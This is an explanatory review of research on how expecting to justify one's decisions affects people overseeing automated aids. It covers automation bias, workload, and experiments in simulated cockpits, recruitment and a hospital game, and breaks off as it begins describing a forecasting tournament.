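# Felt accountability in the human oversight of automated systems: effects on decisions and workload

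## What accountability, oversight and workload mean

Many organisations that automate a decision keep a person in place to check it, and expect that person to answer for the result. In personnel selection, for example, software reads job applications and shows a recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter can follow the ranking or depart from it, and an applicant, a manager or a regulator may later ask why. European law supports this arrangement. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, was to require human oversight of selection systems. In their view, oversight requires the recruiter to assess and verify what the software recommends, not just passively approve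 it.

Felt accountability is how strongly a person overseeing an automated system expects to have to explain their decisions. Researchers have used simulated tasks with pilots and students to study how this expectation affects whether people check the system's work, how much they hand over to it, and how demanding the job feels.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify one's choices to someone who can judge them. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe it as varying in who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for doing well or badly. Changing any of these changes the pressure on the person who must answer. A recruiter who answers to a department head for how well new staff perform has different reasons to be careful from one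 who answers to an auditor for how she compared the applications.

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task or bring about an outcome, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. The recruiter is responsible for filling the post even if nobody ever looks at how she did it. Everyday speech and some research use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a preparedness to account. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, a review of research on organisations, say that accountability requires an audience, usually outside the person, while responsibility does not. But many researchers count responsibility as a part of accountability and accept that people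 can act as their own audience. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that software which weakens its users' sense of responsibility could also erode their accountability.

Legal liability is also different from felt accountability. It attaches to conduct, usually after some harm, and courts have their own tests for it. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab names intent, negligence (a failure to take proper care) and reckless disregard (ignoring known risks). An operator can be negligent without ever having imagined that someone would ask about the decision, and can also dread a weekly review meeting that has no legal force.

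Hall and colleagues argue that a person who expects an evaluation is accountable only if they also believe they might have to explain themselves. A recruiter whose employer's software logs every click may never expect to discuss that record with anyone, so monitoring alone does not make her accountable. Hall and colleagues also require that rewards or sanctions depend on the evaluation, a condition that not every laboratory study meets.

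A statute, job description or reporting line sets out formal accountability. Felt accountability is the person's own expectation of being held to account. Hall and colleagues, following the psychologist Philip Tetlock, treat it as a state of mind, and note that people perceive and cope with the same formal demands differently. For example, two recruiters with identical contracts have the same formal accountability, but they may feel accountable to different degrees if one has a manager who asks about rejected candidates every Friday and the other has not been asked a question in five years.

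### Supervising a machine and working beside it

An overseer monitors an automated system and can accept, correct or stop what it does. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) instead draws on older definitions that separate oversight, which means observing with or without a later intervention, from control, which includes the capacity to act directly. The recruiter has both oversight and control because she sees the rankings and can overrule them.

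In supervisory control, a machine does the task while a person monitors and corrects it. For example, a pilot watches an autopilot hold the aircraft's altitude and takes over if the altitude drifts.

In lateral control, person and machine work side by side and neither commands the other. Wilkins, who calls this interactive control, used a computer game in which the player and a software agent each run a hospital. Each treats its own patients and can send the other a nurse, a doctor or a surgeon. The agent shares roughly as much as the player shares with it. Every four minutes the rush of patients moves from one hospital to the other, so one is usually short while the other has staff to spare. The player cannot overrule the agent and can only decide how much to give it.

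The arrangement affects what the person has to justify. A supervisor has to justify accepting or rejecting a particular output, which may be plainly wrong, while a lateral partner has to justify a strategy, in which there may be no single error to catch. The two earlier studies of accountability and automation that Wilkins found both concerned supervisory control, so their results may not apply to lateral partnerships. This question has become more pressing as machines have changed. Chiou and Lee observe in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that more capable and interactive AI has challenged the older picture of a human supervising a machine in a well-defined task, and that some scholars now speak of human-AI teaming.

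### Omission errors, commission errors and automation bias

An automated aid is a system that detects events, gives advice or acts on a person's behalf. People who rely on one can make an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan.

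A commission error is following wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75 per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, counted two kinds of error people make with an automated aid in a simplified flight task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on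 average, compared with 0.18 for students who faced the same events without it. On another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Overestimating the aid does not explain this, because students guessed that it gave correct directions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

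Automation bias is using automated cues in place of one's own search for information, and it produces both kinds of error. A recruiter shows it when she invites the five top-ranked applicants without opening their files. The definition comes from *Automation Bias*, a study of airline cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which calls such cues a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term only when the contradicting evidence was within the person's reach, and they say it may not cover errors that come from an unreasonable workload. They call the bias weak when people never consult the evidence, and strong when people know of it and follow the machine anyway. This distinction matters for accountability because someone who expects to be questioned has an obvious reason to look at the evidence, but a less obvious reason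 to overrule a machine whose judgement they rate above their own.

### Workload

Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. Researchers agree on little beyond that. In *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) surveyed the definitions and concluded that how to characterise the concept remains uncertain. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, a systematic review, usefully distinguishes two meanings. Workload can mean the amount of work to do in a given time, which an outsider can count, or the experience of doing it, which also depends on the person's resources. Forty applications an hour is the same workload for every recruiter in the first sense but differs between recruiters in the second.

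Demand, effort and performance are also distinct. Demand is what the task requires, effort is what the person puts in, and performance is how well the task goes. *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity over a simulated workday, explains that when performance falls short of what the person wants, the gap can signal a need for more effort. Fatigue adds to the demand, because a tired person must also work at staying fit for the task. Skitka's experiment shows why one of the three cannot be used as a measure of another. On the events that the aid handled correctly, students who had it made 83.03 correct responses and students without it made 71.85, but the two groups rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort.

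The NASA-TLX is a questionnaire in which people rate six aspects of a task's load. According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), mental, physical and temporal demand concern what the task imposes on the person, while effort, frustration and performance concern the person's interaction with the task. If telling people that they will be interviewed afterward makes the work feel heavier, it probably does so through extra effort, worry, or the additional job of preparing an explanation, since it adds nothing to the displays they monitor.

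### How experiments create accountability

Experimenters cannot directly control what participants expect, so they usually tell some of them, before they start, that they will have to justify what they do. They then compare these participants with others who do not expect to justify their actions.

To make half of his participants feel accountable, Wilkins used one line on a training slide to tell them that a subject-matter expert would interview them at the end so that they could "justify your strategies". All participants then played the hospital game for 16 minutes and filled in their questionnaires. He does not report any interviews, but the design did not require them because the treatment was the expectation of being interviewed. Wilkins promised no reward and threatened no penalty, so by the stricter definition of Hall and colleagues, this was a rather weak form of accountability.

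Wilkins told the comparison group that a hard-drive fault had stopped data collection, and he left an unplugged drive beside the computer to make the story believable. This removed any suspicion that someone would examine their play. It also meant that the groups differed in two ways, because one expected an interview and the other believed that nobody was keeping a record. A difference in their behaviour could come from the prospect of explaining their play or simply from the belief that the results counted. A third group, with recording but no interview, would have separated the two explanations. The analysis used data from 40 players, 20 in each group. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2020) appears to report the same experiment.

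Other studies vary the audience and the stakes. *The social context of accountability*, an experiment on performance appraisal, led raters to expect a supervisory review. Some expected feedback on the justifications they gave for their ratings, and others expected a reward. Wilkins notes that in the earlier automation studies, the researcher posed as an authority figure and was present throughout. Participants may have been obeying the person in the room as much as preparing to explain themselves, so he moved the announcement to a slide.

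Researchers also need to check whether the announcement worked. Wilkins found no existing measure of accountability, so he wrote a single question that asked players how prepared they were to justify their decisions and actions in the game to an interviewer. They answered on a seven-point scale from "not at all prepared" to "very prepared". Self-reported preparedness here means this rating, not readiness for emergencies, such as a pilot's ability to take over when an autopilot fails.

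### Three views of what accountability does

The most hopeful view is that accountability makes overseers vigilant, because people who expect to explain themselves take in more information and rely less on the machine. Wilkins based his hypothesis on earlier findings of this sort. Others hold that only some kinds of accountability help, depending on when people learn of it, who will judge them and for what. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, ask when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. A more sceptical view is that accountability cannot make up for missing time, information or authority. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, argue that control enables people to achieve good outcomes while accountability motivates them to, so the two need to match. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy*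 (2026), effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. These views differ on whether people come to feel the accountability that rules assign to them, and whether those who feel it check the machine or settle for the choice that is easiest to defend. They also differ on whether such people give the machine more work or less, and how much the extra care adds to their own workload. Much of the evidence consists of workload and preparedness ratings, so the dispute also depends on the validity of those ratings, the degree to which they measure what researchers say they measure.

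## The view that accountability makes overseers more vigilant

People who have an automated aid tend to pay less attention to other information, so they miss what the aid misses. Advocates of accountability think that expecting to explain one's decisions can reverse this. People who expect questions about a choice need a better answer than "the computer recommended it", and can only get one by looking at other evidence. They then notice and correct the computer's mistakes. For example, a recruiter whose manager asks about rejected candidates opens the files of some whom the software ranked low, and finds that it missed one applicant's ten years of experience.

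The argument could fail in three ways. Overseers might miss errors because they are too busy to check, in which case giving them a reason to check would not help. They might check and still accept the machine's output. They might also work out what to tell the manager without checking anything. Skitka's experiments for NASA provide evidence on whether overseers have time to check and whether they act on what they see. A smaller group of experiments provides evidence on whether accountable people behave differently.

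### Overseers with an aid look less

In Skitka's flight task, students with an aid missed far more of the six unannounced events than students without one, although noticing these events took little more than a glance. The gauges and the map stayed on the screen throughout, and a gauge that moved into its red zone stayed there for ten seconds unless the student pressed a button. Skitka counted any button press, even the wrong one, as noticing the event, so a miss means that the student pressed no button.

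A lack of time is unlikely to explain these misses. The two groups tracked the target about equally well and found the task equally difficult, yet the unaided students noticed 97 per cent of the six events. This is the study's best evidence for the view that accountability makes overseers more vigilant, because a reason to look might help people who are able to look but do not. But on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly for the other group, the unaided students gave the right response only 82 per cent of the time, which suggests that checking everything was harder for about a hundred events than for a few.

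Even more people made errors when instructions were wrong than when they were missing. Of the 39 students in this analysis, one followed none of the six wrong instructions and nine followed all six. Everyone had the same screen and the same warning, so the differences must come largely from how individuals used them. Advocates of accountability can find this somewhat encouraging, since at least a few people stayed alert in conditions where most did not.

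The figures also show how much accountability could improve the scores. The aided students got an average of 11.33 events in 100 wrong. On about five of these, the aid had guided them correctly. The other 6.36 were omission and commission errors. If accountability had removed all of these 6.36 errors and changed nothing else, the students would have scored about 95. But if it had made them ignore the aid out of suspicion, their score would probably have fallen towards the 83.68 of the students who never had an aid. To raise scores, accountability has to make people doubt the aid when it fails and still use it when it is right.

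Skitka also asked the aided students whether they agreed with statements such as "The AMA [automated monitoring aid] allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events". Students who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This fits the idea that people come to see monitoring as the machine's job, and that accountability might lead them to see it as their own again. However, the students answered these questions after the flights, so those who had ignored the gauges may have agreed because of how they had behaved.

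The same problem affects another of Skitka's correlations. Students who guessed that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer omission errors (a correlation of -0.35) and fewer commission errors (-0.44). Suspicion may have led them to check, or they may have checked for some other reason and so discovered more of the aid's mistakes. Skitka writes in her summary that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table shows the opposite.

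### Overseers who look usually act on what they see

People may follow wrong instructions because they don't look at the gauges or because they don't trust the gauges. Accountability corrects the first problem better than the second, so how much it helps depends on which is the cause.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios set in an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. Each scenario described a problem and gave the reliability of both the computer and the traditional gauges, as 99, 80 or 50 per cent. Participants then chose which source to follow. Unlike the students in the flight task, they did not have to search for anything, because the description presented both sources.

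In the aeroplane scenario, the computer and the gauges recommended different actions, and people generally followed whichever was more reliable. None of the three scenarios produced a systematic preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task probably made commission errors because they failed to look for other information, not because they discounted it. She considered this encouraging, since designers and trainers can more easily change what people notice than change a deep belief that computers know best.

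This evidence is indirect. Choosing between two stated percentages on paper is much easier than noticing a discrepancy while steering, and the flight task recorded students' button presses but not where they looked. Another complication is that people in the car and nuclear scenarios leaned towards action when one source called for it and the other called for doing nothing. If leaving a reactor running might release radioactivity, they tended to shut it down even when the warning came from the less reliable source.

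Some of the commission errors in the flight tasks may have come from this preference for action. The aid sometimes wrongly reported that a gauge was in its red zone. A student could have seen that the gauge was normal and pressed the button anyway, because an unnecessary press seemed harmless. Accountability would not necessarily prevent this, since an overseer who expects harsher questions about a missed emergency than about a false alarm has a good reason to press the button.

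Research on newer systems is consistent with both explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users may follow incorrect advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

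### Why expecting questions should lead to checking

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in a 2000 experiment that Wilkins quotes, describe accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways. For example, when an automated aid recommends shutting down the left engine, a pilot who expects a debriefing might imagine being asked how she knew that engine was faulty. She does not have a good answer yet, so she reads the engine gauges. If they show a fault in the right engine instead, she works out which source is wrong before she acts, because the person debriefing her would notice the contradiction too.

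Research that did not involve machines gives this view some support. Wilkins cites an experiment by Philip Tetlock in which accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received. This could matter for automation, because an aid's message is often the first thing an overseer learns about a problem.

The pilot's reasoning depends on what her questioner will accept. If the airline regards "I followed the checklist" as a complete answer, she can prepare for the debriefing without checking the gauges. The argument for vigilance therefore requires an audience that expects overseers to have checked for themselves. Not every manager or auditor expects this, and an organisation that bought the software to save time may be particularly unlikely to ask for extra checking.

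Advocates also need to explain why an organisation cannot simply order people to check, and they can draw on Skitka's second experiment to do so. In it, 144 students did the same flight task in 48 pairs and 48 single-person crews. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also had to verify, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

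Telling students that they must verify did not reliably reduce their errors, and neither did the on-screen prompt. Students told only that they could verify averaged 3.84 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.31 for those told they must, a difference that could be due to chance. Learning about the errors did reduce commission errors, to an average of 2.59. None of Skitka's interventions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment.

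Adding a second person did not help either, as pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Skitka had considered that a partner might make people try harder, or that each might leave the monitoring to the other. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they could not watch the gauges all the time, but both members of each pair knew that monitoring was their job.

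An advocate can say that instructions fail because they do not give people a reason to obey. Wilkins mentions drivers who fall asleep in self-driving cars even though they know they must be ready to take over. The prospect of having to explain themselves might give people that reason.

But Skitka's result could also mean that overseers need information more than motivation, since the training that worked taught students how people go wrong. A study of recruitment software suggests the same. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues told some participants that the system could make errors, told others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a control group neither message. In the first task, the control group spent an average of 47.74 seconds on a detailed view of the dashboard, compared with 73.77 seconds for those told about errors and 54.51 seconds for those told about their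 responsibility. Times varied so much between individuals that the seven-second gap between the responsibility and control groups means very little.

Participants who were warned about errors spent only about half as long as the control group on the summary page above the detailed view, so the warning did not increase every kind of checking. They may have left the summary sooner to look at the details, which is probably what an employer would want. People who checked more in this experiment also tended to choose more suitable applicants, which suggests that checking is worth encouraging in hiring as well as in simulated cockpits.

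The recruitment study tested responsibility rather than accountability, so it does not refute the case for accountability. Its result should still make advocates cautious, because a reminder that the human makes the final decision did not make participants noticeably more careful. Many organisations try to create vigilance by putting a similar statement in job descriptions.

### Experiments with accountable overseers

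The earliest experiments on accountability and automation came from the same group of researchers as the flight task. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were less likely to show automation bias. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it was not necessarily large.

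In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) describe two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, in which participants flew simulated tasks with automated aids. People who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to verify that it was correct and made fewer errors. This combination is what one would expect if accountability reduces errors by making people check. Fewer errors alone could have many other causes, such as faster reactions or more practice.

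These two reports share four authors and both describe two groups of participants, so they may well be about the same experiments. Counting them as independent confirmation of each other would be unwise.

A more serious difficulty is that both reports compare people who felt accountable with people who did not, and experimenters cannot randomly assign a feeling. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case the feeling need not cause the checking. Checking carefully could also make pilots feel more ready to answer for what they had done. In the airline-cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, the accountability that the experimenters assigned had no significant effect on performance.

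The 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick better supports this view. According to Wilkins, the researchers held some participants accountable and not others, and the accountable group made fewer omission and commission errors. When experimenters decide who is accountable, a difference between the groups is less likely to reflect how conscientious people already were. Wilkins takes the result as evidence that accountability can improve how people monitor automation.

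*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) reports a later experiment with a different task, in which 52 students did a simulated combat-identification search with the help of an automated aid. In real combat, a mistake in this task could mean firing on one's own side or failing to recognise an enemy. The aid was 60 per cent reliable for some students and 80 per cent reliable for others, and only some students were accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among the accountable students.

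A student who always followed the aid would be wrong on 20 per cent of cases if the aid was right 80 per cent of the time, and on 40 per cent if it was right 60 per cent of the time. Accountable students did not show this increase in errors with the worse aid, so they must have relied at least partly on their own view of the scene. In particular, they seem to have noticed when the aid was failing, which supports the vigilance view.

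The same pattern could also appear if students ignored the aid. They would make equal numbers of errors whether it was good or bad, and they would lose any help the better aid could give. Shah and Bliss interpret the result as a sign that accountability may improve identification and reduce the harm from unreliable automation. That interpretation is reasonable, but it calls for caution because the sample was small. If each student took part in only one of the four combinations of aid and accountability, there were about 13 in each.

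This study and the 2000 experiment both support the view, since accountable people monitored an aid better in two quite different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes about as strong a claim as this evidence supports when it says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

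Much of this research used students, who had no career at stake and had learned the task that day. Professionals could be more careful because they know the dangers, or less careful because experience has taught them that the aid is nearly always right. Mosier and colleagues found that among commercial pilots, as among students, those who felt more accountable checked more and made fewer errors. This is some evidence that the student results apply to professionals, but it does not show that an airline can create the feeling in pilots who lack it.

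Another possible weakness of the earlier studies is that an experimenter was present. Wilkins recalls the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because an authority figure urged them to. A student might check the gauges more often because the person in charge clearly wants it, and then stop when that person leaves. Few recruiters or night-shift operators work with a supervisor nearby.

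Advocates can reply fairly convincingly that company alone does not make people vigilant, since the pairs in Skitka's second experiment did no better than the students who worked alone. A fellow student is not an authority figure, so this does not rule out that an authority's presence matters. But players in Wilkins's hospital game who learned of the interview from a slide still behaved differently from those who did not expect one. The game shows that accountability can influence people without an authority in the room, but not that it makes them check for errors, because it had no faulty gauge readings to catch.

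Advocates say much less about how long the effects of accountability last. Wilkins notes that most of the experiments appear to have been short and that nobody knows how long the effects persist. He suggests that if an organisation has to renew them constantly, accountability may not be much use in some systems. In Skitka's first experiment, students flew for about 67 minutes and the aid failed them on twelve events, or roughly once every five and a half minutes. Someone who checked the gauges would soon have found a mistake and had a reason to keep checking. A recruiter might check the software's rankings for months without finding anything wrong. She would naturally check less over time, particularly if her manager also stopped asking.

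The students in Skitka's study knew that the gauges were always right, so anyone who checked them knew what to do. Most overseers have no equally reliable check. The recruiter can compare the software's ranking with an applicant's file, but the file does not contain the correct ranking. Even after reading it carefully, she may be unsure whether the software was wrong or she missed something. Expecting to be questioned could then lead her to spend longer on each file without making better decisions.

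The scenario studies partly address this. Their gauges were sometimes only 50 or 80 per cent reliable, and people still tended to choose the better source. However, Skitka told participants exactly how reliable each source was, which employers rarely know and software companies may not tell them. Shah and Bliss used a more realistic task, in which people searched a scene for enemies without a perfect instrument to check their judgement against, and accountability still seems to have helped. It probably helps most when overseers can find good evidence against the machine with reasonable effort, and least when their only alternative to the machine's judgement is a guess.

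People overseeing real systems also have far more to check than four gauges and a map. Wilkins gives the example of a large drone, which nobody could watch in every detail without becoming overloaded. He suggests that accountability might direct an operator's attention to the duties that most need a human, such as navigation or reconnaissance, but notes that earlier research had only compared accountable people with others and had not tried to direct their attention. A drone operator who expects questions only about navigation could also follow the route more closely but look less carefully at the camera images.

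## The view that only some kinds of accountability improve judgement

Some researchers hold that only certain forms of accountability improve judgement, because people who expect to be questioned prepare for the questions they anticipate. An overseer whose manager only wants to hear that she followed the software may check less than she would if nobody were going to question her. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, accountable participants made fewer errors. This finding is compatible with the view, because a different audience might have produced a different result.

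### Seeking an audience's approval

Much of this view comes from Philip Tetlock. Psychologists had often studied judgement by giving one person a problem in a laboratory, with nobody to answer to. In *Accountability* (1985), Tetlock compared decision makers to politicians, who want to keep the approval and respect of the people they answer to. He meant this comparison to complement research on how individuals process information.

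A decision maker who knows what her audience thinks can win approval most easily by agreeing. Tetlock and Mellers call this attitude shifting, and worry about intelligence analysts who support politicians' mistaken views because they fear giving unwelcome news. Agreeing takes little thought, and an overseer who does it will be right only as often as her audience is.

An overseer who does not know what her audience thinks needs a decision she could defend to almost anyone. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that people in this position usually think more systematically and even-handedly. She might imagine one questioner who trusts the machine and another who doesn't, then look for evidence that would satisfy both, a practice psychologists call pre-emptive self-criticism. If she finds her first impression was wrong, she can still change her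 mind without embarrassment.

Once the overseer has committed herself, changing her mind means admitting a mistake to the people whose approval she wants. This gives her a reason to collect arguments for what she did, which Tetlock and Mellers call self-justification. They cite research in which accountability made people more defensive and more attached to sunk costs (money or effort already spent that they can't get back). Self-justification can look like diligence because the overseer reads files and writes down reasons, but she is mostly looking for evidence that supports her decision.

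Tetlock and Mellers also separate what people say they think from how they actually think. An overseer who agrees with her manager in public may still privately believe that the machine is wrong. The organisation then gets a bad decision and also loses a warning about its software, since she will report that it works well.

### One recruiter and three audiences

Suppose recruitment software recommends rejecting an applicant because it does not recognise her foreign engineering degree. A recruiter who read the applicant's file would see that the degree meets the requirement. Tetlock's theory predicts what the recruiter would do if accountable to each of three audiences, but these predictions are not experimental results.

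If a reviewer answers to a manager who chose the software and often praises it, she will probably accept its recommendation. The manager will like the answer "The system ranked the candidate low", and reading the file could only give her a reason to disagree with him, so she may not open it at all.

Now suppose she learns, before she sees the list, that a reviewer from another department will ask her to explain some of her decisions. She doesn't know what the reviewer thinks of the software. He might ask why she ignored its advice or why she followed it, so she needs reasons based on the applicant's qualifications. She reads the file, finds the degree and probably invites the applicant.

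In the last case, nobody mentions a review before the recruiter rejects the applicant. The applicant complains, and a month later the company opens an inquiry. The recruiter then reads the whole file for the first time, as she would have for the reviewer, but now she wants to show that the rejection was reasonable. She notices a gap in the applicant's employment, decides that the degree was less relevant than it looks, and reaches the opposite conclusion from the one she would have reached for the reviewer.

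The inquiry has this effect because it came as a surprise. A recruiter who knew from the start that the company investigates every complaint would have been accountable before she decided, and might have read the file in time. The theory also predicts that a recruiter whose manager distrusts software would reject good advice too readily. An experiment would need to include both good and bad advice to detect these differences, since a recruiter who always agrees with the software decides correctly whenever it is right.

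### The conditions under which accountability reduces bias

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. Their other conditions are that the audience wants accurate judgements and is interested in how people reached them, not just in a particular result, and that people see the audience as reasonably well informed and as having a legitimate reason to ask.

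The theory explains why timing matters and why it matters that the audience's views are unknown. The other conditions make it harder to win approval without thinking well. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, give the example of an audience that rewards forecasters for funny explanations, which would encourage jokes without improving the forecasts. A poorly informed audience causes a similar problem, because if a reviewer cannot read an engine gauge, a pilot can satisfy him with a confident story.

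Legitimacy matters because people may resent questions from someone who has no right to ask, or who seems to think badly of them. Patil and colleagues note that people react badly to controls that portray them as lazy or incompetent. They suggest that small changes in wording could matter, such as telling people that they "will be required to" explain their conclusions instead of asking them to, but they say researchers have not yet fully investigated these effects.

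Wilkins's hospital game meets several of the conditions, since players knew of the interview in advance and had no obvious way to find out what their interviewer thought. The game is therefore a favourable test of accountability, and its results may not carry over to workplaces where staff know what their manager thinks of the software.

An experiment with advertising professionals shows what can happen when people know the views of those they answer to. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) asked account, research and creative staff from several agencies to take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes encouraged them to emphasise information that would be acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. No machine was giving advice, but these were professionals doing familiar work, and they behaved rather like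 the recruiter whose manager loves the software.

### When thinking harder does not help

Even accountability to a good audience can make some errors worse. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which accountability made people more easily distracted by cues of little use in finding the right answer. Psychologists call this error the dilution effect, because useless information weakens the influence of useful information.

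Suppose, for example, that half of all applicants could do a job well, and that one applicant's result on a practical test raises her chance to 80 per cent. Her file also mentions that she plays tennis and has a brother in the navy. Neither fact is relevant to the job, so the right estimate is still 80 per cent. But a recruiter might treat each fact as weak evidence that she is an ordinary applicant, with a 50 per cent chance, and average it with the test result. The recruiter's estimate would then fall to 72.5 per cent if he gave the test three quarters of the weight, and to 60 per cent if he conscientiously weighted the test and the two facts equally.

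Expecting questions could push a reviewer to give every fact in a file equal weight, even irrelevant ones. She can easily imagine someone asking why she ignored part of the file, and "I considered everything" sounds like a good answer. Equal weighting would help her if the extra facts were relevant.

One problem with the idea that accountability works by making overseers look at more information is that more information doesn't always help. In Skitka's flight task, checking more of it was nearly always useful because the gauges were always right. But an applicant's file mixes useful facts with useless ones, and a recruiter who reads all of it may end up rejecting a correct ranking.

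Having to give reasons can also make people prefer options that are easy to explain. Patil and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which people who had to justify their procedures showed the decoy effect. Suppose a recruiter is choosing between an applicant with ten years' experience and a test score of 60 and another with five years' experience and a score of 80. A third applicant, with nine years' experience and a score of 55, is worse than the first in both respects and should not affect that choice. But the recruiter now has an extra reason to choose the first applicant, because he is clearly better than the third.

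Accountability sometimes changes which errors people make without reducing the number of errors. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. The evidence is clear in many cases, but in the rest, innocent and guilty countries look much alike. Pressure cannot help the analysts tell these countries apart, but it can change how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. An analyst who fears missing a weapons programme will accuse many innocent countries, while one more worried about false accusations will miss some guilty ones.

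An overseer who expects to be questioned only about missed faults may overrule the machine at the slightest doubt. She will then catch more faults but also reject more good advice. An organisation that counts only missed faults will think her judgement has improved.

### Answering for the process or for the result

People may have to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A recruiter under process accountability might have to show her notes comparing the applicants, while under outcome accountability she might have to answer for how well the new employees perform after a year.

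Organisations can combine accountability for outcomes with accountability for process. Tetlock and Mellers give an example from finance, where some firms reward employees for profits but limit the risks they may take with the firm's money. An employee who breaks the limits can lose her job even if she makes a large profit.

Process accountability has generally done better in laboratory research. Patil and colleagues list experiments in which it made people less likely to persist with failing investments, more thorough in searching for information, and better calibrated in the probabilities they gave. People are well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.

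Psychologists have suggested two explanations. People who answer for results may become so anxious that their thinking grows rigid, whereas those who answer for their methods know they will be safe if they follow a sensible procedure. Process accountability also gives people some idea of what to do, while an overseer who is only told to be right gets no guidance on how.

Process accountability also seems fairer when results depend on luck. A recruiter can compare applicants carefully and still hire someone who leaves after a month for family reasons.

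Both forms can go wrong. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can turn into a bureaucratic ritual, in which people spend their effort on convincing superiors that they are rigorous. An overseer might complete a checklist without thinking about the items. Outcome accountability tempts people to manipulate results. At the food company Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. A recruiter scored on successful hires might similarly try to avoid vacancies that are hard to fill.

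Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to most workplaces. Experimenters usually did not tell participants in the process condition what their audience would count as a good procedure, while participants in the outcome condition often knew what standard they had to meet. The careful thinking that researchers credited to process accountability may therefore have come partly from not knowing what the audience wanted. Employees in a company with a written procedure know what is expected, and may follow the procedure even if it is bad.

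Participants who had to justify their process also usually expected an interview about it, which may have made them feel that the experimenter valued their opinion. Those who answered for outcomes were often not offered one. Respectful treatment could explain some of the difference between the two groups' judgements.

The best form of accountability may also depend on the task, as de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) argue in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*. According to Patil and colleagues, de Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability worked better on simple tasks that people could solve analytically, while outcome accountability worked better when people had to judge a pattern as a whole. Checking whether an applicant has a required licence is more like the first kind of task, and judging whether she would suit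 a team is more like the second.

### A forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues tested these forms of accountability over ten months, much longer than a laboratory session. They used the August 2014 to June 2015 season of a multi-year forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts until each question closed. Some worked alone and others in teams.

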